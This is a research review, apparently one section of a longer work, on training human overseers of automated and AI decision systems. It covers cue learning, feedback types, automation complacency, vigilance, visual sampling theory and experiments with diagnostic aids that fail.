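Suppose that when the clerk's indicators all look bad, the refusal is wrong 70% of the time. The clerk should flag every such refusal. In the other 30% of cases, a colleague will report that the refusal was right, and the clerk can't tell from the report whether the judgement was unsound or merely unlucky. A clerk who changes approach after each such report will get worse. One who flags a random 70% of these refusals, to match how often they are wrong, will be right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, instead of 70%.

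Holzworth describes two experiments with 268 students in which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) studied the temptation to abandon an imperfect rule. Their rule gave the right answer 70% of the time, and students could choose whether to use it. Students warned against abandoning it were among the best performers, as were those who earned no money for accuracy. The others changed strategy more often after mistakes. People who had expertise, or thought they had, used the rule less and did worse.

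Chance also makes it hard to compare indicators. If one indicator is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and they err independently, the worse one will be right at least as often in about three out of ten runs of 20 cases. With runs of 200 cases, this happens only about one time in fifty. Few people could keep a tally that long in their heads, and an overseer with four indicators would need to keep several.

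In a small experiment, Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) gave 30 students outcome feedback (the right answer after every trial), information about how the cues related to the outcome, or both. Outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and even hindered it. Feedback at work may be less reliable, since the colleague who checks a flagged refusal can be mistaken. Connolly and Miklausich found in the same year that errors in outcome feedback reduced performance, mainly by making people less consistent.

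Outcome feedback can still help people learn to weigh cues. In a 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, 57 people learned to use three cues over 200 trials. They had the cues in the right order of importance after 40 trials, and their accuracy reached about 0.73, compared with 0.83 for perfect use of the cues. *Strategy Development and Feedback Processing During Complex Category Learning* concludes that training with feedback may be more likely to lead people to the best strategy in uncertain tasks. Outcome feedback is less effective when there are more cues to adjust. In 1984, Wigton and colleagues found that medical students who received only outcome feedback on simulated diagnoses partly corrected the weight they gave to the most important signs but changed little in how they used the others.

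### Which part of cognitive feedback helps

Cognitive feedback can tell trainees how the indicators relate to the outcome, how they have been weighing the indicators, or how the two compare. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor separated these three parts in a 1989 review and called the first task information. Their review suggested that when cognitive feedback improved performance, task information was responsible.

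Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, asked 133 students to predict how many games major league baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received task information, information on their own weighting, both, both plus functional validity information, or no feedback, and then predicted again. All three groups with task information did better than the group with no feedback. Information on their own weighting did not help by itself, and neither it nor functional validity information improved predictions when added to task information.

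Students in the different groups gave similar ratings for how understandable and helpful the feedback was. An employer who judges a course by asking trainees whether it helped could therefore keep the wrong parts. But the experiment had only about 27 people per group, so it could have missed a small benefit from the other parts. It also tested people immediately after the feedback, and on the same kind of prediction.

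Other experiments also support the value of task information. In 1965 Newton gave different combinations of feedback to people predicting students' grades, and accuracy rose significantly in the three groups that were told how well each cue predicted grades. Nystedt and Magnusson found the same pattern in 1973, and no further gain from telling people about their own weighting, but they had only 12 judges. In a study by Wigton and colleagues, medical students diagnosed urinary infections more accurately when a computer compared their weights with the correct ones. That comparison includes the correct weights, so task information alone might have worked as well.

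Learning how they have been weighing the cues helps people so little possibly because they already know. In 1973, Brehmer and Qvarnström gave 60 students a fictitious medical task. The students could report their own weights quite accurately but couldn't work out the best weights from experience. Other research has found self-knowledge to be more limited, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises it as real but partial and dependent on how researchers measure it. But even someone with no self-knowledge would need the correct weights before knowing what to change.

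Feedback about oneself may also be a distraction. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 results on many kinds of feedback. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. Feedback was less effective the more it drew attention away from the task and towards the self.

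The wider evidence for task information is positive but modest. Karelaia and Hogarth compared how much people improved between the first and last blocks of trials in different learning studies. Task information added about 0.1 to the product of matching and consistency, after adjustment for starting level and task features. They found no benefit from outcome feedback or from information on one's own weighting. But task information had no statistically significant effect on accuracy itself, and the studies differed in many other ways.

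How trainers express the information also matters. If unusually high and unusually low refusal rates both signal a fault, the correlation between the rate and faults could be close to zero. A clerk told only this figure would ignore a useful indicator. Hammond reported in 1971 that graphs and verbal descriptions of such curved relations helped people, but correlation-based descriptions did not.

Labels can also interfere with how people weigh indicators. Miller (1971) told people the true correlations between three cues and examination results, but gave some of them false labels that implied different correlations. Almost everyone given the false labels did worse, and only the statisticians were unaffected. The word "confidence" on a readout may similarly mislead even a clerk who knows that the figure is a poor guide.

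### When the cues are yes or no

Most of the evidence for task information comes from tasks with numerical cues and outcomes. But overseers often have to make a yes/no decision from yes/no indicators, such as whether a test passed.

The largest experiment of this kind is discouraging. Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, had 972 students predict over 300 trials whether an arrow would point left or right. The two cues were whether a figure was a square or a triangle and whether its bars were vertical or horizontal. In one version the shape was useless, while in the other both cues were informative, but the bars more so. Everyone saw the right answer after each trial. Every 10 or 20 trials, most groups also saw a five-second message with the correct weights, their own weights, both, or their percentage of correct answers. The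 messages covered recent trials, all trials so far, or both, so most entries in the table are ranges.

| Feedback in addition to the right answers | Correct in last 100 trials, shape useless | Correct in last 100 trials, both cues informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 71.1% |
| Correct weights | 73.4–75.1% | 67.4–70.1% |
| Own weights | 72.8–75.6% | 69.9–71.0% |
| Both sets of weights | 70.4–75.0% | 65.6–70.5% |
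| Percentage correct | 71.3–76.9% | 69.7–72.2% |
| Always following the bars | about 82% | about 80% |

None of the messages reliably improved accuracy. Castellan also looked at how people responded to each combination of cues, and found that the messages about weights tended to move people away from the best strategy. This effect occurred mainly early on and had largely faded by the last 100 trials.

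The design explains some of this failure. In both versions the best strategy was to follow the bars every time, even when the shape was informative, because the bars were the better guide whenever the two disagreed. A message that gave shape a weight of about 0.36 was accurate but may have encouraged people to follow the shape some of the time. In the last 100 trials of that version, people with no extra feedback followed the shape in about 26% of disagreements, compared with 27% to 35% in the groups that saw the correct weights, with or without their own.

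Messages about recent trials were also very noisy because each covered only 20 trials. A cue with a true weight of 0.36 could easily show 0.15 in one message and 0.55 in another. The messages gave a number for each cue but did not indicate which arrow the vertical bars favoured, so students had to learn that from the outcomes.

In *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009) tried to explain why extra feedback usually helped with numerical cues but failed or did harm with yes/no cues. Across three experiments with yes/no cues, they found that extra feedback could help if it allowed people to infer which way each cue pointed. Extending training from one session of 240 trials to three sessions over three days hardly raised performance above the level of the first session, so more practice did not make up for the lack of better information.

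People in these experiments seemed to consider each cue separately and add them up, although the true relation was more complicated. Overseers who do this risk making mistakes, because what one indicator means often depends on another. For example, the housing office's test score is reassuring about typed payslips but gives no information about photographed ones. Edgell and Castellan showed in 1973, with 198 students and yes/no cues, that people can learn such combinations from outcomes, but a trainer who knows about one would do better to explain it.

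### When explanation and feedback are the same

If a trainer tells the clerk before any practice that photographed payslips lead to wrong refusals, this is conceptual instruction. If the trainer says the same thing after 50 practice cases, it is task information, which psychologists call cognitive feedback even though it doesn't depend on anything the clerk did. Björkman recognised this in 1972, when he called task information given through instructions "feedforward".

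Feedback differs from explanation as an intervention only when it depends on the trainee's own judgements, as outcome feedback and information about how the trainee weighted the indicators do. In Balzer and colleagues' experiment, the useful part of the feedback was an explanation of the indicators.

This helps explain the 1977 control panel experiment, in which diagnostic rules helped trainees with new faults but an account of how the plant worked did not. Both were conceptual instruction, but a rule such as "a high level with a low outflow means an obstruction" describes what a combination of readings indicates, much as task information does. Trainees who learn how the plant works have to work this out themselves. For people overseeing AI, a list of the conditions under which each indicator misleads is closer to the diagnostic rules, while a lecture on how neural networks learn is like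 the account of the plant.

Practice is still necessary, because knowing the right weights doesn't make people apply them consistently. In one of five experiments that Brehmer reported in 1979, practice made people's judgements less erratic but didn't change the underlying way they used the cues. In lens model terms, it raised R_s but did not change G. Consistency is also easy to lose. When Rothstein (1986) trained 80 students and then put them under time pressure, their judgements became erratic on the more complex tasks, although their weights were as good as before.

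Explanation has its greatest advantage when the right weights change, as they may after a software update. In a 1965 experiment, 29 nurses learned the order of importance of three cues within 20 trials. After 100 trials, the experimenters made the best cue worthless and the worthless one best. The nurses needed more than 40 trials to relearn the order, even though they saw the correct answer every time. A clerk who rarely learns the outcome could take months. An employer could explain the new weights as soon as it knew them, but it would first have to find them by checking a sample of the updated system's decisions, including unflagged ones.

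## Monitoring an automated task while doing two others

Knowing what the indicators mean only helps an overseer who looks at them, and most overseers have to break off from something else to check a screen that usually shows nothing wrong. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied this situation with NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer simulation of cockpit work. The person at the screen has three tasks at once:

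- Tracking: a target keeps drifting away from the centre of a window, and the person steers it back with a joystick.
- Fuel management: the person switches pumps on and off to keep the tanks at the right level.
- Engine monitoring: the person watches a set of gauges and responds when a pointer leaves its normal range.

A program can take over any of these tasks. In the experiments on complacency, it monitors the engines and handles most malfunctions itself. The person does the other two tasks by hand and must also catch the malfunctions the program misses.

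### What people miss

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 24 non-pilots four half-hour sessions on the battery. For some, the program caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) throughout. For others it caught 9 of 16 (56.25%) throughout, and for the rest it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, collected further papers from the same laboratory, including one that compares eight experienced pilots with twelve non-pilots.

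| People and conditions | Share of malfunctions the person caught |
|---|---|
| Non-pilots, no program, all three tasks by hand | about 75% |
| Non-pilots, program of constant reliability | about 32% of those the program missed |
| Non-pilots, program of alternating reliability | about 82% of those the program missed |
| Pilots, no program | about 70% |
| Pilots, program of constant reliability | about 55% of those the program missed |

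People who could catch three quarters of the malfunctions by themselves caught only a third of those that a steady program missed. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes with the program. Pilots did better than non-pilots, but they also got worse once the program was running.

Complacency on this scale can cancel out the benefit of automation. If the program catches 14 of 16 malfunctions and the person catches 32% of the other two, together they catch 14.6, or about 92%, compared with the 75% the person catches alone. But if the program catches only nine, and the person still catches 32% of the rest, together they catch 11.2, or 70%, which is worse than having no program. With a good program, the total rises even though the overseer is hardly looking, so an employer who tracks only the total is unlikely to notice the complacency.

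The program that alternated was right 72% of the time on average, between the two constant levels, so average reliability can't explain why people monitored it so much better. They probably never came to believe that it needed little checking. Few employers would make a system less reliable every ten minutes to keep its overseers alert, but the result shows that people with three tasks have enough time to catch most failures.

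Another 16 people only had to monitor the gauges, without tracking or fuel management. They caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the program's reliability was constant. So the malfunctions were easy to see, and the people doing all three tasks missed them because they were also doing the other two.

*Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, by Singh, Singh and colleagues, reports that moving the gauges to the middle of the screen, near the tracking task, made no difference in a 1994 experiment. They conclude that people's attention fails and that the cause is not simply where they look, so a person can apparently look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

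Poor monitoring can also have causes other than too much trust. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) describes earlier research in which people looked at the automated task less often when the tracking task became harder, even though they also trusted the automation less. They seem to have looked away because they were busy. Telling such people to be more suspicious would probably not help much.

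### Rare failures and long watches

The vigilance decrement affects people even when they have only one thing to watch. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in steps and occasionally took a double step. They missed noticeably more of the double steps after the first half hour of a two-hour watch. Unlike complacency, this decline doesn't require automation or a competing task, and an overseer can suffer from both.

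The program in the 1993 experiment missed at least one malfunction in eight, far more than most employers would accept. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with a program that failed only once. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the first ten.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also tested whether people would notice a single failure, this time over three sessions. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. When the automation was about as reliable as real systems, people monitored it very poorly. They did worse on displays that took more thought to read, and got worse as they gained experience with the system. The more reliable the automation was, the more people trusted it and the worse they monitored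 it.

Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation that reports two studies of the same design, also found that people who trusted automation more and used it more often were worse monitors overall, though this is only a correlation. The decline with experience matters more for training, because it means that a test at the end of a course measures overseers at their best. A year of watching a system that works will tend to undo what the course achieved, and each improvement to the system gives them fewer failures to notice.

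Experiments with a single failure are realistic but imprecise, because each person contributes only one catch or one miss. If half of 20 people catch the failure, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 72%.

### How often an overseer needs to look

A missed failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a person who checks a gauge as often as is sensible will still miss some faults. To show complacency, researchers have to compare how often people look with how often a good observer would.

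John Senders had worked out such a standard in 1964, and *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) reprinted and extended it. The theory assumes that people can attend to only one instrument at a time. If a reading varies at up to W cycles a second, an observer has to look at it at least 2W times a second to follow it. Each cycle contains a rise and a fall, and someone who looks less than twice per cycle can miss one of them.

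How long each look takes depends on how precisely the observer has to read the instrument:

D = K·log₂(A/E) + C

Here D is the length of a look in seconds, A is the typical size of the reading's swings and E is the error that the observer can tolerate. The logarithm gives the amount of information in the reading, in bits. K is the time it takes to read one bit, and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes and taking the shortest possible look. The share of the observer's time that an instrument takes up, T, is the number of looks a second multiplied by the length of a look:

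T = 2W·D

The shares for all the instruments add up to the observer's total workload. Suppose an overseer watches four indicators that vary at different speeds, and each look takes 0.4 seconds.

| Indicator | W (cycles a second) | Looks needed a second | Time between looks | Share of the overseer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 seconds | 4% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 seconds | 8% |
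| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 seconds | 16% |
| D | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.25 seconds | 32% |
| Total | | 1.5 | | 60% |

One more indicator as fast as D would add 32%, bringing the total to 92%. Although 8% of the overseer's time would still be free, two indicators will sometimes need a look at the same moment, and one will have to wait. Senders and colleagues therefore proposed analysing attention with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. If the need for a look arises at random moments, the standard formula gives an average wait of 0.3 seconds when the overseer is busy 60% of the time, and 2.3 seconds at 92%. The two fast indicators each need a look every 1.25 seconds, so an overseer with an average wait of 2.3 seconds would regularly miss changes in them.

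Other duties take time away from monitoring. An overseer who spends half of every minute steering an aircraft can't also spend 60% of it checking four indicators, however conscientious they are.

Training can shorten each look, but only up to a point. Suppose K is 0.05 seconds per bit, C is 0.2 seconds per look, and the overseer must distinguish about 16 levels of each reading, or 4 bits. A look then takes 0.4 seconds, as in the table. If a trainer teaches the overseer that four levels are enough, each reading contains 2 bits and a look takes 0.3 seconds. The five indicators would then take up 69% of the overseer's time instead of 92%. Even if taking in the readings took no time, C alone would take up 46%.

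The interface designer can reduce W itself, for example by showing the average of the last ten readings instead of each one. The indicator then moves more slowly, so people can check it less often, but a sudden fault also takes longer to show up.

The 2W rule applies to someone who wants to reconstruct every movement of a reading. Senders and colleagues point out that most people only check whether the reading is within its limits. They need to look again only when there is a real chance that it has gone out of range since the last look, so they can wait longer if the pointer was in the middle of its range than if it was near the edge. This would be a useful habit to teach. Because people who only check limits can look less often, the percentages in the example are too high for many jobs.

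The rule also helps identify when lack of time is not the problem. The housing clerk's chart of refusals gains one point a day, so following it takes almost no time. If the clerk stops looking at it, the reason is that it rarely shows anything interesting or that other work seems more urgent. The activity log grows with every application, so lack of time could explain why the clerk stops reading it.

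### More practice and feedback

Longer practice, the simplest remedy to try for poor monitoring, did not clearly improve it in two similar experiments. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which people practised all three tasks by hand for either 30 or 60 minutes before the program took over the gauges. The extra half hour did not reduce complacency. In the other experiment, from 2005, the group with longer practice caught slightly more failures, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups got worse over time. Longer practice did make the work feel less demanding.

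Another of the 2005 experiments found that the length of practice with the program running had no effect on how many failures people caught either, although the program's reliability did. Singh, Tiwari and Singh similarly gave 120 non-pilots 30 or 60 minutes of training with a program of low, moderate or high reliability. People became more complacent when reliability was high and constant. The program also missed some malfunctions during training, so the training was a mild form of failure exposure.

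The last of the 2005 experiments added feedback on performance, which made no difference to detection. However, people who were told they had succeeded reported putting in less effort afterwards.

None of this is very surprising given the 1993 results. People caught about three quarters of the malfunctions when they did all three tasks by hand, and nearly all of them when the gauges were their only task. They already knew how to read a gauge, so more practice could only improve a skill they had. Hearing how well they did gave them no information about when to look. Still, a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a small benefit, and these experiments tested only an hour or so of practice.

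### Training people to divide their attention

Variable-priority training aims to improve how people divide their attention between tasks. Trainees practise all the tasks together, but the trainer keeps changing which one matters most. In one block they might focus on the gauges and let the tracking slip, and in the next they would do the reverse. They learn how much attention each task needs and what happens to the others when they give it more. Daniel Gopher and colleagues developed the method in the 1980s, partly with a demanding video game.

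Metzger and colleagues tested this training on the NASA battery in 2000 and reported that it reduced complacency. The result is encouraging because the training addresses what people in the earlier experiments seemed to lack. However, it comes from one short conference paper about people who had only just finished training, so it provides little evidence about whether they would still divide their attention this way after months with a system that rarely fails.

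### Ten minutes of manual control

In 1993, Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy tried switching the program off for part of the session. Eighteen non-pilots worked through nine ten-minute blocks with a program that caught 87.5% of malfunctions. One group had to monitor the gauges by hand during the fifth block. Another group had to do so only if they had been catching fewer than about 55% of the malfunctions the program missed. A control group kept the program throughout. A tone and a message gave people 30 seconds' warning before each change.

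According to the paper in Morrison's collection, all the groups caught about 35% of the failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual block, the two groups eligible for it caught about 62%, and the control group did not improve in this way. Experienced pilots also monitored better after a manual block. The benefit faded over the following blocks, but in a further experiment, people who had two manual blocks half an hour apart maintained better monitoring.

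Singh and colleagues found that half an hour of extra manual practice before the watch made no reliable difference. By contrast, ten minutes of manual work in the middle of the watch nearly doubled the share of failures people caught. If manual work helped by making people more skilled, the timing shouldn't matter so much and the benefit shouldn't fade within the hour. The manual work more likely got them back into the habit of looking at the gauges and reminded them how often something goes wrong.

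These experiments had only about six people in each group. The papers give hit rates but not false alarm rates, so some of the improvement could have come from a lower criterion for responding. The control group had no change of routine, and ten minutes of some other activity might have woken people up just as well.

Switching a task between a person and a program too often seems to harm performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, a program took over the tracking task for two minutes at a time, between three and ten times in 20 minutes. In a preliminary analysis, performance got worse as the number of switches rose. The decline seemed smaller when people decided when to switch.

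An employer could use the same idea with an AI system. The housing clerk might decide ten applications each day without seeing the system's proposals, then compare the results. This would keep the clerk in practice at reading payslips and would also reveal some errors that nobody had flagged. It would take working time, and the clerk would have to keep doing it for as long as they had the job.

### Learning what a signal looks like

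In a simpler task, training with prompts and immediate feedback worked well. In 1969 Attwood and Wiener compared two groups who learned to detect signals on a visual display. One group only practised. The other had three 50-minute sessions with a training device that let them choose how often signals appeared. They could set the device to warn them when a signal was coming (cueing), to show immediately whether they had been right, or both. They could also switch both off to test themselves.

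When both groups later did the standard task without help, those who had used the device detected far more signals without raising more false alarms, so their sensitivity had improved. The design does not show which part of the training was responsible, because people who chose a faster schedule also saw more signals, and that alone might have helped.

Cueing probably works because it shows people a signal while they are looking for it. Someone who practises without cues never finds out about most of the signals they miss, so they can't learn from them. Cueing is useful when signals are hard to recognise. It would have done little for people in the NASA battery, who recognised malfunctions easily when they had nothing else to do. Attwood and Wiener's trainees had only one task, so their success doesn't show that cueing would help someone who is monitoring a system while doing other tasks.

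### What simple practice can't do

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that it "cannot be overcome with simple practice". Parasuraman worked on many of the experiments they reviewed, but Bailey and Scerbo's results from another laboratory also suggest that experience makes monitoring worse.

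The word "simple" matters in the review's conclusion, which fits the experiments in which people just spent more time on the tasks. Variable-priority training is also practice, but it teaches people to control how they divide their attention. Attwood and Wiener's training helped people recognise a signal, which is a different problem from finding the time to look for one. A manual block in the middle of a watch seems to work more like a break than like training, because its effect wears off.

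An employer therefore needs to find out why overseers are missing faults before choosing a training course. It can give them the same cases with no other duties. If they still miss the faults, they need to learn what the faults look like. If they catch them, more lessons about faults won't help, and the employer should reduce their other duties, train them to divide their attention, or schedule some manual work.

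Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic about automation bias. They conclude that training and instructions can't prevent it, though the instructions in the experiments they reviewed may have been poor. Their conclusion still supports the worry that the awareness the AI Act asks for will achieve little by itself.

### Taking over after the automation fails

After noticing a failure, the overseer has to do what the automation didn't. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. The students accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them on to the next one and kept them from flying too close together.

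For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the two aircraft to a higher altitude. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft that were at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to decide which of those pairs were in danger. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

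The two groups resolved about the same share of the missed conflicts, but the group whose automation normally did the whole job took 12.1 seconds longer. Keeping people involved in the decision seems to help them take over faster. The students with highlighting also raised more false alarms, perhaps because it drew their attention to pairs that came close without being in danger.

Before the main task, the students spent an hour judging 560 pairs of aircraft, each shown for 3.5 seconds. Students in an earlier study by the same group hadn't done this, but with the automation that resolved conflicts by itself, the two sets of students were about equally accurate and equally fast at taking over. This is weak evidence because it compares separate studies, but it agrees with the finding that extra manual practice doesn't help people monitor automation.

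Griffiths and colleagues also asked whether an employer could predict when overseers would fail. The simulation paused every three minutes so the students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue the factor was 1.40. This complicates the case for manual blocks, because switching off the automation adds to the workload of someone who may already be struggling. Manual blocks would be safer in quiet periods.

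Unexpectedly, students did better when they trusted the automation more than they usually did. Their odds of resolving a missed conflict rose by a factor of 1.36, whereas Bailey and Scerbo had found that trust went with poorer monitoring. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a student's trust may rise because they have learned to predict what the automation will do. If so, trust could be helpful when it comes from knowing where a system fails rather than only from a long run of successes.

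However, several of these findings contradict the group's earlier study, in which higher trust made people slower to take over and workload had no effect. So the ratings are not yet a sound basis for deciding when an overseer needs a change of task. In the 1993 experiments, a manual block at a fixed time worked about as well as one that depended on how people had performed, and a fixed schedule is much easier to run.

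## Practising with a diagnostic aid that sometimes fails

People check a reliable system less and less, especially when they have other tasks to do. An employer can warn them that the system may fail, or let them practise with one that does fail. A warning takes almost no effort, but practising with failures takes hours and requires a system that can be made to fail on cue. Between 2006 and 2012, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments that show what experiencing real failures adds to a warning.

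### A spacecraft with an automated aid

Their participants operated AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. It was based on an earlier simulation that Hockey and colleagues had built to study stress. Five subsystems automatically keep the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within their target ranges. Occasionally a valve leaks or jams, or a sensor breaks, and the operator has to identify the fault and order the right repair.

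An automated aid does much of this work. When it detects a fault, it raises an alarm, names the cause and lists the steps for dealing with it. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past four minutes, but each of these stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds. AutoCAMS logs every click, so the experimenters can measure how much people check. Operators also have to write down a reading every minute and click on a connection symbol whenever it appears, and checking takes time from both duties.

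The aid can fail in two ways, each leading to a different human error. If it raises no alarm and the operator misses the fault, the operator makes an omission error. If it names the wrong cause and the operator orders the repair it recommends, the operator makes a commission error. The housing clerk would make an omission error by overlooking a missing document that the system should have requested, and a commission error by approving a wrong refusal.

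### Two missed alarms in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23, excluding one who hadn't followed the instructions. The students first spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the diagnostic aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it could fail and told them to check it.

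Half of the students then practised for an hour with an aid that handled all ten faults correctly. For the other half, the aid missed two of the ten. To make sure these students noticed the misses, the experimenters had them write down every fault and told them every 20 minutes how well they had done.

In the test, everyone worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid dealt correctly with the first nine, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. The experimenters counted an omission error if someone had not acknowledged a fault the aid missed by the time a reading passed the outer limit of its range.

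| Result in the test | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The percentages for the first miss correspond to eight of ten people and two of eleven, so they are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap had closed by the second miss, because the students who had only been warned had now experienced a failure themselves. One failure during the test seems to have taught them as much as two failures in training had taught the others. But they learned it by overlooking a fault, which could be fatal in a real spacecraft.

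Everyone heard the warning, so the experiment can't show what effect the warning had on its own. It also can't separate the effect of the failures from the effect of the feedback about them. A trainee who overlooks a missed alarm and isn't told may conclude that the aid works perfectly. Bahner and colleagues don't report how often people acknowledged faults that weren't there, so some of the improvement could have come from a lower criterion for reporting a fault. But the students who had met failures also opened about a third more readings when there was no alarm, and that extra evidence should have helped them tell faults from normal operation.

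### Distrust of the function that failed

The two missed alarms did not improve how students checked diagnoses. On average, students in both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and similar shares of each group accepted the wrong one.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found the reverse. Trainees who had experienced false diagnoses from the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard a warning. But they looked at the readings no more often than the warned group while the aid reported no fault, which is when they would have had to notice a fault it had missed. Experiencing a failure apparently teaches people to distrust the function that failed but not the rest of the system.

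A likely reason is that the two kinds of checking are separate habits. To catch a missed alarm, an operator has to keep opening readings while everything seems fine. To catch a wrong diagnosis, they have to open a few particular readings after an alarm and before ordering the repair. In the 2008 test, people who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other.

It is reasonable to distrust only the function that has failed. If an aid has unreliable alarms but sound diagnoses, an operator wastes time by doubting both. However, trainees may remain complacent about any function that worked throughout their training, so Bahner and colleagues recommend exposing them to failures of every function. That is practical for an aid with two functions, but a housing system that reads payslips, looks up income limits, requests documents and drafts letters can fail in many more ways, and the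 trainer may not know them all.

The evidence for this rule has gaps. It rests partly on finding no difference between small groups. With 11 or 12 people in each group, an experiment would more often than not miss a real drop in commission errors from 74% to 40%. The finding that false diagnoses did not improve monitoring between alarms came from an exploratory analysis. Muir and Moray also found in 1996 that distrust did spread from one function of a system to another. Still, the two Berlin experiments exposed people to opposite failures and got opposite results, which would be unlikely if the type of failure made no difference.

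### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

About 80% of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the 2008 test had opened too few readings to see that it was wrong. The others had opened every reading they needed but still accepted the diagnosis.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found this second pattern more often. In their first experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid, which diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong. Although the experimenters had told them to check every diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students accepted the wrong one, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings. Their training had prepared them to solve the problem, since 13 of 14 students who faced the same fault without the aid identified it.

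The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it were "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that they kept up the routine of checking but had stopped paying attention to what they saw. Programmers can also check superficially. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), they were often highly confident while missing silent defects in a coding agent's work.

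An employer who logs which panels a clerk opens could record a perfect check even if the clerk took nothing in. Asking the clerk what the panels showed would be a better test.

Even with these errors, the students were better off with the aid. They diagnosed almost all faults correctly when it was right and 57% when it first went wrong, compared with 91% for students who always worked by hand. If those rates held, students would do better without the aid only if it were wrong more than about one time in five. They would probably become more careful if it failed that often.

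### The second failure

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested how long the lesson of a single failure lasts. All 88 students had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand and had heard that the aid was imperfect. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, one earlier failure |
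|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Experiencing one failure of the aid reduced commission errors from 20% to 5%. Overall, people were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Among those who had experienced an earlier failure, the only two errors came after the longer run. The effect of that failure may have been starting to fade, but two errors are too few to tell.

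The students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Over two hours, they opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. Someone relying only on a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the early failure no longer affected the students' behaviour.

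After the final diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked each student what they had seen. Of the 11 who had accepted the diagnosis, six hadn't opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but couldn't correctly report what they showed. Three of these four said the flow of nitrogen was normal, when it was much lower. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it.

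Two hours is short compared with a job, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of experience with automation usually develop over months or years. Bailey and Scerbo's participants monitored less well as they gained experience. AutoCAMS also makes it easy to learn from a wrong diagnosis, because the alarm light stays red if the operator orders the wrong repair. The housing clerk gets no such signal after approving a wrong refusal.

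### What a warning can do by itself

Recent experiments with AI advice have compared different warnings without any failures in training, and their results seem to conflict.

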